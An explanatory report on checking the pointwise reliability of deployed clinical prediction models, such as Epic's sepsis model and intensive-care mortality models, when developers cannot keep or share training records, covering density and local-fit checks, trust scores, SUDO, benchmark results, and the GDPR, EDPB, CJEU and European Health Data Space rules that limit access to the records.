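# Checking deployed clinical models for reliability without keeping or sharing the training data

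## What is a reliability check, and what does it compare a patient with?

A clinical prediction model is an algorithm that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to compute the risk that the patient has a disease or will suffer some later event. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* gives two well-known examples: EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death after heart surgery, and QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of ischaemic disease of the heart or brain and helps doctors decide on preventive treatment. A reliability check is separate software that runs beside such a model and grades its predictions as trustworthy or doubtful. Many of these checks compare the new patient with the patients whose data were used to build the model, but a hospital that only uses the model seldom has those patients'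 records.

### How a model is built and tested

The developer, the organisation that builds the model, starts with training records, which are patient-level data with known outcomes. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers (in a simple model, one weight for each predictor) until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. Testing the finished model on the same records overstates its performance, because training fits some of the random variation in the data along with the real pattern. This is called overfitting, and *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* explains that it is worse when the dataset is small. Developers therefore often hold back some patients from training as a test set and measure performance on them.

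The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A model's good score on a test set is evidence of how well it will perform on other patients from the same population, but a hospital elsewhere has a different population. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software, trains its prediction models on data from a small number of hospitals and offers them to its customers. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its model for sepsis (organ failure caused by infection). Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled outside evaluations covering 922,754 patients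 and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

The second version does much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four US health systems. But the score threshold for catching 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, even though every site had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases than Emory did.

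Good average performance can hide large differences between patients. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, estimated how many similar patients each prediction is effectively based on. They fitted five kinds of model to data from 23,034 American heart-attack patients. The five performed almost identically on patients from other countries, with AUROCs of 0.82 or 0.83. The typical prediction from logistic regression, the simplest model, was based on the equivalent of 2,532 similar patients, but its least supported prediction was based on only 12. For the random forest, which averages many decision trees, the typical figure was 4. Developers' choices also affect individual predictions. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* found that 3.8 million people in England could be misclassified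 as needing statins depending on which heart-risk model a doctor used. Standard population-level measures did not detect this instability.

### Dataset shift and the out-of-distribution patient

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) looked for it in the records of 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The study includes an example of each common cause of shift.

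- **A new population.** Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not transfer the other way. Among patients aged 65 or older that second move cost 0.05 of AUROC.
- **New equipment.** In February 2015 two of the hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, with a high-sensitivity version. The monitoring software found no shift, so a new instrument is a reason to look for trouble and no proof of it.
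- **New practice over time.** One hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, BNP (used for heart failure) and D-dimer (used for clots). The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

Shift can be slow or sudden. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 admissions, the model missed one more of the 11 sepsis cases and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89 patients. As an example of sudden shift, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients setting off sepsis alerts rose from 9% three weeks before a health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it.

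The distinction between covariate shift and concept drift matters for everything a check can find. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs, such as different patients or different laboratory values. Under concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so the same laboratory values now go with a different prognosis.

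A single patient unlike those in the training records is out-of-distribution, or OOD. Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, created an extreme OOD case by training a model of death in intensive care on men only and then applying it to women. The reliability check they tried passed 44% of predictions for women and 47% for men, evidently because most of the women looked much like the men on the variables the model used. Azizmalayeri (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, benchmarked existing detection methods on tabular medical data and similarly found that they catch obvious cases but struggle with subtle shifts. Subtle shifts are worth catching because, in the same thesis, both intensive-care and fall-risk models made worse predictions for OOD patients.

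### One patient, or the whole stream

Pointwise reliability is the degree of trust that a model's prediction for one patient is correct. Nicora and colleagues illustrate it with a model that gives a patient a 0.89 probability of having a tumour. This is above the 0.5 cut-off, so the model classifies the patient as positive. A pointwise check then indicates whether to trust that classification, using either a second number, such as 0.7, or a yes or no.

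Monitoring a stream of patients is different from checking a single patient. The Toronto software tested statistically whether patients from the latest 14 days, taken as a group, differed from the earlier population. Hospitals can collect the data for this routinely. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes an imaging system that logs the input and output of every prediction, so that staff can follow drift in the inputs continuously. From an alarm of this kind, a hospital can learn that its model needs attention, but a doctor can't learn whether the model is reliable for a particular patient. One very unusual patient in an otherwise ordinary two weeks will barely change the statistics. The result also depends on the period chosen. The Toronto group found no shift when they took the COVID-19 period as a whole, but a clear one in April 2020,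 during the first wave.

A doctor can't wait to see whether a prediction about an individual patient comes true, because they have to act before the outcome occurs. Waiting for outcomes can work for checking the model across a stream of patients, but it is slow. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) contrasts credit-card fraud, where the truth is mostly known within days, with clinical prediction, where it may take years. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm that fires when precision, the share of positive predictions that turn out right, drops by more than 5%. The alarm fired soon after the model began to degrade when outcomes were available instantly, but never fired when they arrived a month late. This was largely because the delay took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, but a real hospital would have been using the degraded model throughout that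 delay.

The outcome can also mislead once it arrives. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that a model's own recommendation may change what happens next. If a sepsis alert prompts early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. A check at run time, when the model makes its prediction, therefore has to work without the outcome, using only the new patient's data, the model, and whatever is still available from the training.

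### The density principle and the local-fit principle

Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, a short guide to safe and reliable machine learning, set out two principles for judging a single prediction. The density principle is that the new case should be close to the training samples. The local-fit principle is that the model should have been accurate on the training samples close to the new case. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, trace both ideas to work by Leonard and colleagues in 1992, and note that both depend on how "close" is defined. Plain distance between measurements is a common choice, but it can place two patients far apart even when the model treats them as alike.

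A density check needs only the training patients' predictors, while a local-fit check also needs their outcomes, because it counts how often the model was right about those patients.

In an invented example, a model predicts death in hospital from two variables, age and blood lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen. The training patients were all aged 50 to 90. Nearly all those with lactate below 2 lived, nearly all those above 6 died, and around 4 the outcomes were thoroughly mixed. The model predicts death for anyone with lactate above 4.

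Suppose a 20-year-old arrives after a seizure with a lactate of 9, a level that often falls on its own in such a patient. The model predicts death. The five nearest training patients were in their fifties, with lactates around 8, and all five died. The model predicted all five deaths correctly, so local accuracy is 100% and the local-fit check passes the new prediction. The density check flags it because the new patient is very far from those five.

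The next patient is 70, with a lactate of 4.1. Many training patients had a similar age and lactate, so the prediction passes the density check. But the model predicted that the five nearest training patients would all die, and two of them lived. Its accuracy on those five is 60%, so a local-fit check with a threshold of 85% flags the prediction. More training patients of the same kind would not help, because age and lactate alone do not separate those who live from those who die.

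Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2024) ran essentially this experiment on simulated data in *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They trained a random forest on 800 points with two variables and two overlapping classes, then tested it on data that included 1,200 points moved away from the training data. Their density check flagged 938 of the 1,200, or 78%, and the rest lay where there were also training points. Their local-fit check flagged the band where the classes overlapped. Because they had built both faults into the data, the result confirms that the two checks detect different faults, as intended, but it doesn't show how often either fault occurs on a ward.

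A flag means that the training data give a prediction little support, but the prediction may still be right. In the intensive-care experiment of Nicora and colleagues, the two checks together flagged 55% of patients. This group included all of the model's errors, but nearly three quarters of the flagged predictions were correct. The model was right about all 1,424 unflagged patients, but only eight of them died, so almost all of these correct predictions were of survival, which the model predicted for the great majority of patients.

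Both checks can miss concept drift. Suppose treatment improves and most patients with a lactate of 7 now survive. A new patient with that lactate has many close neighbours in the training records, and the model was right about them, so both checks pass a prediction that is now probably wrong. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* makes the related point that finding no difference in the distributions of predictors or outcomes does not establish that no shift has occurred.

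### Who holds what

Three parties are involved. The original data owner is the hospital or registry that collected the training records. The developer trained the model and held those records or had access to them. The deploying hospital has the finished model and its own patients. One organisation can have more than one role. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the four health systems each held the local records used for fine-tuning, while the training data for Epic's original model came from elsewhere. The four systems also analysed their own patients separately and pooled only the results, so no patient data passed between them.

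The hospital deploying a model needs the check but usually doesn't have the training records. Thomassen and colleagues assume that end users usually have no access to the development data. Peracchio and colleagues give three reasons for this: privacy, data owners' reluctance to hand over even encrypted records, and the large size of some training sets.

Keeping the training records means the developer or the data owner still stores them after training. Sharing them means the deploying hospital gets a copy. Using them remotely means the hospital sends a query about its new patient and receives a score, while the records stay where they are. A developer who had to delete the records after training can offer neither a copy nor a remote service, though the original owner might. Remote use also raises its own privacy question, because information about the new patient may have to leave the hospital.

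There are three ways to check a model's reliability without giving the hospital the training data. The hospital can use a check that does not need the training data. The developer can compute a compact reference summary from the training records and ship it with the model instead of the records. Or the check can run where the records are held, so that the two sites exchange only the query and the answer.

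## Why do many checks ask for the training records themselves?

The most direct way to check whether a new patient resembles the training patients is to keep the training records and search them for every prediction. Checks that use only the finished model avoid this search but tend to detect less. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared out-of-distribution detectors on two public intensive-care databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV. Detectors added to a finished model did poorly by themselves but improved substantially when combined with a distance measure.

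### Distance to the nearest training patients

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a standard version of nearest-neighbour distance that uses an encoder, the part of a neural network that turns an input into a list of numbers.

1. The software passes every training record through the encoder and rescales the resulting lists to the same length.
2. For each training record, it measures the distance to the k-th nearest other record. The developer chooses k.
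3. It sorts these distances and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the training records lies above it. With 1,000 records and a share of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest distance.
4. When a new patient arrives, it measures the distance to the k-th nearest training record and flags the patient if that distance is above the threshold.

Only the last step happens at run time, but it needs all 1,000 encoded records because any of them might be among the nearest. The chosen share is also roughly the false-alarm rate, so the software will flag about 5% of patients from the original population even if nothing has changed. For a short table of laboratory values, the software doesn't need the encoder. It can put the values on a common scale and measure the distances between them directly.

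*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) uses the same distance to estimate density as k / (n × V), where n is the number of training records and V is the volume of a ball around the new patient just large enough to reach the k-th nearest record. The more variables there are, the faster V grows with the ball's width. Doubling the width cuts the estimated density to a quarter with two variables and to about a thousandth with ten.

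A single distance threshold treats all regions of the data alike, although training patients may be tightly packed in one region and thinly spread in another. The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, corrects for this by comparing the density around the new patient with the density around that patient's nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means that the patient is about as isolated as the neighbours are, and a value well above 1 marks an outlier. Suppose a new patient is 2 units from the nearest training patients. If those patients are about half a unit apart, the factor is about 4. If they are 2 units apart, as very old patients might be in a mostly middle-aged dataset, the factor is about 1 and the patient passes. At run time the software needs the predictors, but not the outcomes, of all the training patients, and a density for each, which the developer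 can calculate in advance.

### Checks that also need the outcomes

The trust score does need them. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, begin by dividing the training records according to outcome. Within each group they discard a chosen fraction of records from the sparsest regions, since these may be outliers. For a new patient, the software then finds the nearest remaining record with the predicted outcome and the nearest with any other outcome. The score is

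trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

Suppose the model predicts death and, among the remaining patients, the nearest survivor is 1 unit away and the nearest patient who died is 2 units away. The trust score is 1/2, or 0.5. A score below 1 is a warning because the patient is closer to someone whose outcome differed from the prediction. However, the score depends only on the ratio of the two distances. Distances of 3 and 1 give a score of 3, and so do 30 and 10, so a patient unlike anyone in the training records can still score well. The trust score therefore can't replace a density check.

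On five standard datasets with few variables, Jiang and colleagues found that low trust scores identified wrong predictions more precisely than the model's own confidence did. The advantage shrank as the model became more accurate. On image datasets the score gave little or no improvement, and on the hardest, with 100 kinds of object, the result was essentially negative. Their theory guarantees only that, under their assumptions, a model with a high score probably agrees with the best classifier anyone could build from the same variables. If those variables don't separate patients who live from patients who die, even the best classifier will often be wrong.

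Local accuracy, the measure behind the local-fit check, needs the outcomes as well. Take the invented model from the previous section, which predicts death when lactate is above 4, and a new patient aged 64 with a lactate of 4.4. The model predicts death. These are the five nearest training patients:

| Age | Lactate | Model's prediction | Outcome | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 4.3 | Death | Died | Yes |
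| 65 | 4.6 | Death | Died | Yes |
| 62 | 4.5 | Death | Died | Yes |
| 66 | 4.2 | Death | Lived | No |
| 64 | 3.9 | Survival | Died | No |

The model was right about three of the five, so local accuracy is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.75, the check flags the prediction.

Five neighbours can only give a local accuracy of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so a threshold of 0.75 requires at least four correct out of five. With so few neighbours, chance can easily change the result. A model that is right about 80% of such patients in the long run will still fall below the threshold in 26% of random groups of five, while one that is right about only 60% will pass in 34% of them. Using more neighbours reduces this noise, but the extra neighbours are less like the new patient.

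Overfitting also inflates local accuracy when the neighbours are training patients. Nicora and colleagues allow the neighbours to come instead from a validation set of patients from the same population whom the developer kept out of training. This gives a fairer estimate, but the hospital would still need individual records. Replacing each outcome with a mark for "right" or "wrong" does not help much either. If there are only two possible outcomes, anyone who has the model can run it on the stored predictors and use the mark to work out what happened to the patient.

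### Retraining with the new patient added

An older method that Nicora and colleagues review needs the whole training set. The software stores the model's prediction for a new patient, then adds that patient to the training records, using the predicted outcome because the real one is unknown. It retrains the model and compares the new prediction with the stored one. If the probability changes a lot, the patient's record added information that the training records lacked, so the original prediction had little support.

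The hospital would need every predictor and outcome, the training software, and time for a full training run per patient. It could not do these runs in advance, because the new patient has to be in the data. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) describes a related method that retrains a model 100 times, either on resampled training data or on the same data with different random starting points, and measures how much each person's predicted risk varies. The new patient is not part of the training, so a developer could finish all 100 runs before the model reaches a hospital.

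### SUDO and the labelled data behind it

Some checks on whole groups of patients also need training records. *SUDO*, short for pseudo-label discrepancy (Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), evaluates a model at a new site where nobody knows the outcomes yet. It sorts the new patients into bands by predicted probability and estimates how mixed the outcomes are in each band.

Suppose 50 new patients have a predicted risk of death between 0.2 and 0.3. SUDO temporarily labels all 50 as survivors, adds 50 training patients who died, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. It then labels the same 50 new patients as deaths, adds 50 training patients who survived, and trains another classifier. SUDO tests both classifiers on a separate set of patients with known outcomes. If the classifier that treated the new patients as survivors does much better, most of them are probably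 survivors. If the two do about equally well, the new patients are a mixture of survivors and deaths, and the clinical model's predictions in that risk range are unreliable.

SUDO needs no outcomes from the deploying hospital, but it needs two sets of labelled data from elsewhere, each containing both classes. The first is a set of training records, and each run uses as many of them as there are sampled new patients. The second is a held-out set for comparing the classifiers, and its labels have to be accurate. When the researchers randomly flipped half of these labels in a simulation, the correlation between SUDO and the model's real performance fell from 0.99 to 0.33.

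SUDO worked well on groups when the labels were sound. Kiyasseh and colleagues tested it on two skin-cancer models whose AUROCs had dropped from 0.88 and 0.92 on their original data to 0.56 and 0.67 on 656 images from Stanford. SUDO's correlation with the true share of malignant lesions in each band was −0.84 for one model and −0.76 for the other (the minus signs reflect only the direction in which they took the difference). They say SUDO is not practical for judging a single patient, because training a classifier takes a reasonable number of cases.

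### What the checks achieved in intensive care

Nicora and colleagues tested a combined check that counted a prediction as reliable only if it passed both a density test and a local-accuracy test. The density test counts how many of a patient's variables fall outside borders drawn from the training data, and needs only a few stored numbers per variable. The local-accuracy test searches the training records. The researchers compared the combined check with an uncertainty score based on the predictions of the 100 decision trees in their random forest. This score needs no stored records at run time.

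The first experiment used 6,000 simulated points with two variables and two overlapping classes, one four times as common as the other. The model was trained on about 800 points, split evenly between the classes, and the local-accuracy threshold was set at 0.75. Points of the rarer class were then shifted before testing. Both the uncertainty score and the combined check flagged the region where the classes overlapped. On the shifted points, however, the uncertainty score passed most of the wrong predictions and flagged many of the correct ones. The model's AUROC was 0.75 on the points this score passed and 0.72 on those it flagged, so the flag carried little information. With the combined check, the AUROCs were 0.86 and 0.64.

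The men-only clinical experiment described earlier used MIMIC-III, an older intensive-care database from the same family as MIMIC-IV. After removing patients with missing values, the researchers had 4,480 who survived their hospital stay and 768 who died. The test set held 2,273 women and 893 men kept out of training. The combined check marked 45% of the predictions as reliable, compared with about two thirds for the uncertainty score.

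| Outcome and prediction | All test patients | Reliable by the combined check | Reliable by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived, predicted to survive | 2,658 | 1,416 | 2,010 |
| Died, predicted to die | 31 | 8 | 0 |
| Survived, predicted to die | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Died, predicted to survive | 447 | 0 | 129 |

(The article's running text attaches these results to the wrong methods in places, but the table captions and the percentages agree with the columns above.)

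The combined check's perfect record on predictions of survival is strong evidence that it catches errors. The model predicted survival for 3,105 patients, and about 14% of them died. The check passed 1,416 of these predictions, and all were correct, whereas 1,416 chosen at random would have included about 200 patients who died. The printed counts for the flagged group omit ten of the deaths the model missed, but this is probably a misprint, because according to the text all the errors were in that group. If those ten had passed the check instead, its error rate would still be below 1%.

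There is almost no evidence about predictions of death, because the reliable set contains only eight of the 478 deaths. All eight predictions were correct, but that is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%, so a doctor would have learned little about which predictions of death to believe. The main cause was the model, which correctly predicted only 31 of the 478 deaths. Overall, it was right about just one more patient than it would have been by predicting survival for everyone.

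The uncertainty score did worse. It passed predictions of survival as reliable for 129 patients who died, and it passed no correct predictions of death. But it also passed 50% more patients than the combined check. A stricter threshold would probably have removed some of those 129, so a fair comparison would have each method pass the same number of patients.

The experiment provides less evidence about detecting an unfamiliar population. The odds of a woman being flagged were 1.144 times those of a man with the combined check and 1.135 times with the uncertainty score. The researchers point out that the combined check was better at flagging women, but the two figures are practically the same.

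### Five checks on the same patients

A single experiment can't show which check works best, and researchers have mostly tested their methods on different data. Correia, Paredes and colleagues (2025) ran five checks on the same task in *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability*. They used 4,412 patient records from a private hospital in Indonesia, with age, sex and six blood measurements, to train a logistic regression that predicted whether each patient would be treated as an inpatient or an outpatient. The model had an accuracy of 73% and an AUROC of 0.76. Correia (2025) explains in a later master's report, *Estimating Pointwise Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Context*, that they deliberately chose a modest model to leave enough errors for the checks to find.

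Two of the methods, subtractive clustering and DBSCAN, group the training patients into clusters and score a new patient by the size of the cluster they fall into. The distance method counts the training patients within a fixed radius who had the predicted outcome. The interpretable confidence measure (ICM) weighs neighbours who had the predicted outcome against those who didn't, and counts closer neighbours more heavily.

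The last method combines density and local fit by multiplying three numbers: the number of training patients within the radius (divided by nine and capped at 1), the share of them who had the outcome predicted for the new patient, and the share for whom the model makes that same prediction. If six training patients are within the radius, five of them had the predicted outcome, and the model makes the same prediction for all six, the score is 6/9 × 5/6 × 1, or about 0.56.

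The researchers divided the scores, which run from 0 to 1, into ten bands and counted the errors in each. They repeated the whole process ten times with different random splits of the data. The table gives the averages for the roughly 330 predictions of outpatient care in each run.

| Method | Predictions in lowest band | Error rate | Predictions in highest band | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
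| Subtractive clustering | 299 | 30% | 25 | 24% |
| DBSCAN | 214 | 28% | 63 | 26% |
| Distance | 56 | 33% | 127 | 21% |
| ICM | 212 | 36% | 0 | – |
| Density and local fit | 65 | 39% | 25 | 8% |

A good check should have many errors in its lowest band and few in its highest. Neither clustering method came close to this. The distance method put more than a third of these predictions in its highest band. A fifth of those were wrong, because a crowded neighbourhood can contain many patients with each outcome. ICM ranked predictions sensibly, but its formula gave almost none of them a score above 0.5. When the researchers changed the formula, the scores spread over the whole range.

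Combining density and local fit worked best, though the gain is smaller than it appears from the 8%. Only 25 of the 330 predictions reached the highest band, and the error rate in the band below was 16%. The result also falls far short of the perfect record in the intensive-care experiment. The two results don't contradict each other, because the data, the model and the check were all different, but a hospital shouldn't expect every prediction labelled "reliable" to be correct.

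The benchmark has the same gap as the intensive-care experiment for the less common prediction, which here is inpatient care. Correia and colleagues report no errors in the top two bands for these predictions, but on average only about two of the 112 in each run scored that high. They acknowledge that the small number may have influenced the result.

The gap was wider still when Correia applied the same five methods to 1,363 patients with acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one) at a hospital in Coimbra, Portugal, where the model predicted death. The combined method again performed best, and Correia reports that it reached zero error for predictions of death in the highest bands. But the accompanying counts show no predictions of death in the top two bands in any of the ten runs, so no patients' outcomes support that figure. Across all three datasets, the checks that combine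 density and local fit could identify trustworthy predictions of the common outcome, but they rarely rated a prediction of the rarer one as trustworthy.

All five benchmarked methods use training data to score each new patient, and most of them search it record by record. Nicora and colleagues acknowledge that their own method requires access to the training data, which may be "unfeasible or even impossible" because of its size or because of privacy. For models like these, privacy is the larger obstacle. The Indonesian training set had 3,970 rows and eight predictors, which would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet. Size can matter for imaging, where one of the datasets used to test SUDO had 302,436 training images. Nicora and colleagues suggest storing only the most informative training examples, which would reduce the size, but each stored example would still be a real patient's record.

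## Which privacy and ownership limits keep the records away, and what do safety rules still demand?

Laws or contracts usually prevent training records from being passed on with a model, though people often read these rules as stricter than they are. Under safety law, regulators still expect a developer to know how its model performs after release.

### Keeping and shipping records under the GDPR

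The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning information about a person whom someone could identify by means reasonably likely to be used. A developer that replaces names with codes, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation, usually still holds personal data because the key linking codes to names exists.

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars later uses that are incompatible with them. A hospital measures a patient's lactate to treat that patient, and using the result to check a model's predictions about patients in another city is a different purpose. The GDPR treats later scientific research as compatible if the organisation applies safeguards. Training a model may qualify as research, but running a commercial product's daily checks on a ward is much harder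 to classify that way.

A developer can deal with much of this by naming reliability checking as a purpose from the start. The European Data Protection Board brings together the national regulators who enforce the GDPR. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) advises those regulators to expect some detail about a model's purpose even during development, including whether the developer intends to sell it. The Board also accepts that avoiding errors and bias can justify using personal data, if the stated purpose clearly includes this and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

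That last condition comes from data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may use only the personal data it needs. The legal case for using the training records in reliability checks therefore weakens as the alternatives improve. A developer can hardly argue that searching the records is necessary if a compact summary flags the same patients, but has a good argument if the summary misses unreliable predictions that the search would catch.

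Under the GDPR's storage limitation rule, an organisation may keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. The rule does not require developers to delete the records as soon as training ends, although some think it does. If a developer has a lawful purpose of monitoring the model and needs the records to do so, the rule lets it keep them for as long as hospitals use the model. Keeping them only in case they turn out to be useful would breach the rule.

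Article 9 gives health data extra protection by prohibiting their use unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. These include the patient's explicit consent and the provision of health care by people bound to secrecy. There are also exceptions for research and for public health, the latter expressly including the quality and safety of medical devices, but both apply only where an EU or national law provides for the use and for safeguards. Member states may add conditions for health data, so a developer with patients from three countries may have to meet three sets of conditions. The EDPB also cites a Court of Justice ruling that one sensitive item brings a whole dataset, including its harmless columns, under the prohibition if the items could not be separated at collection.

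The right to erasure creates more work for a developer that ships records than for one that keeps them. A patient who withdraws consent can demand deletion if the developer has no other legal ground for holding the data, with exceptions such as where a law requires the developer to keep the data or where deletion would seriously impair research. Suppose 30 hospitals have received a copy of the training records and one patient's erasure request succeeds. The developer must delete its own copy and tell all 30 hospitals, unless telling them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Keeping track of every copy for as long as the model is in use is harder than deleting one row from a nearest-neighbour index, which is technically easy.

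### When a model or a summary is itself personal data

A developer who ships only the model, or the model with a reference summary, may still face these limits, depending on what someone could recover from the files. Responding to a request from the Irish regulator, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For the model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about any person in the training data from the model itself, or obtain such data, even by accident, by querying it.

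Regulators decide this case by case, and the developer has to supply the evidence. The EDPB mentions tests against membership inference, or working out whether a given person's record was used to train the model. It warns that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested. It also distinguishes a model open to the public from one that only an organisation's staff can use, since fewer people can attack the second. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the protective measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty of accountability.

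The EDPB's opinion is about AI models, but the legal definition of personal data is the same for a reference summary, so it makes sense to apply the same test. Simple models should pass it fairly easily. A logistic regression with eight predictors has nine parameters, so fitting it to 3,970 patients gives about 441 patients per parameter. The ratio of training data to parameters is one of the things the EDPB says developers should document.

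A nearest-neighbour index is the opposite case because it has one row for every training patient, whereas the EDPB says AI models usually do not contain records that anyone could isolate. Encoded rows may still be personal data, since the EDPB notes that information can relate to a person even in a form only a machine can read. Most proposed summaries lie between these two cases, and whether they reveal patients is a technical question for a later section.

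If the model or summary contains personal data, the deploying hospital processes data about the training patients whenever it runs the check, and needs a legal ground to do so. The EDPB also expects the hospital to have looked into whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. If both are anonymous, the GDPR covers only what the hospital does with its own patients' data. The EDPB expressly left the special rules on health data out of its analysis.

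### One dataset, two legal answers

A coded dataset can be personal data for the organisation that sends it but not for the one that receives it, under the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, but had not told these people that Deloitte would receive them. The Court held that pseudonymisation can, depending on the circumstances, prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, in which case the data are not personal for that recipient. The case arose under the privacy regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR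 defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same words.

A developer might therefore send coded training records to a hospital that can't identify the patients, but it should be cautious about relying on this. The Court sent the dispute back to the lower court, and it also ruled that the duty to inform people depends on what the original holder knows when it collects the data. The SRB had to tell people about the transfer whether or not the data counted as personal data in Deloitte's hands. A developer likewise has to include hospitals in its privacy notice, even if they will see only coded records.

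Hospitals are also unusually well placed to identify patients. Deloitte had comments about a bank, whereas a hospital can compare the training data with its own medical records. A hospital in the same city as the one that supplied the data has probably treated some of the same people, and an admission date, an age and a rare diagnosis may be enough to find them. A hospital 1,000 kilometres away would usually find nobody. The developer would therefore have to assess the risk separately for each customer, which is workable only with a small number of hospitals.

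### The Digital Omnibus has not changed the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Part of it would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data and made it depend on who holds the data. The law firm Legance (2026) reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed this in February 2026, arguing that the change contradicted the case law and would materially narrow the concept of personal data.

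The member states took their side in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, this position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. An earlier Council of the EU working paper proposed that the EDPB issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents other people from identifying someone. Such an opinion would help a developer more than a new definition, because it could specify which measures are enough for a table of laboratory values.

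The Council's text would also make it easier to use personal data for AI. The campaign group noyb objects strongly in *AI* (2026), arguing that the text would automatically give companies an overriding "legitimate interest" in such use, with no material safeguards. White describes the same part more neutrally, as clarifying the lawful ground for AI training data and the need for safeguards, and mentions new safeguards for sensitive training data. Even if noyb is right, a legitimate interest would not by itself lift the separate prohibition on using health data.

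None of this is law. The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position, and *Digital Omnibus*, a 7 December 2026 notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks have paused because the largest political group is split. A developer planning a check now has to work with the current GDPR.

### A model trained where the records cannot leave

The European Health Data Space, set up by Regulation (EU) 2025/327, will make it normal for developers to train models on records they never possess. Its rules on reusing health data for purposes such as research apply from 26 March 2029, or from 26 March 2031 for some categories, including genomic data. Finland has already run a similar national system for several years.

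A developer will go through these steps:

1. It applies for a permit from a health data access body, a public authority that each member state must set up. The Regulation lists training and testing algorithms, including those in medical devices, as a permitted purpose.
2. The access body places the data in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system in which the developer can work. The data are anonymised, or pseudonymised if the developer shows that anonymised data would not be enough.
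3. The developer trains and tests its model there.
4. It asks to download the results. The access body reviews the request and may release only non-personal data.
5. The permit ends after at most ten years, with one possible extension of up to ten more. The access body must then delete the data from the environment within six months.

The download rule covers data and has no separate category for trained models, so an access body will have to decide whether a model file is non-personal. The EDPB's test is the obvious one to use. The table applies that test to four things a developer might want to download.

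| File | What it contains | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a logistic regression | One number per predictor and a constant | Release |
| Lowest and highest training value of each variable | Values that may each belong to one patient | Release after trimming or rounding |
| Neural network with millions of weights | Possibly some patients' details | Release only after testing |
| Nearest-neighbour index | One encoded row per patient | Refuse |

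So neither the standard form of the density check nor a local-fit check that searches individual records can leave the environment. The law does not stop the developer from running either check inside while the permit lasts, or from computing a summary there and asking to take it out. But any summary has to be computed before the access body deletes the data.

If the developer asks, the access body may store the formula it used to build the dataset, so that it could rebuild it under a new permit. This is a partial remedy, because the rebuilt dataset might not match the original. Patients can opt out of this kind of reuse at any time, and an opt-out applies to permits granted after it.

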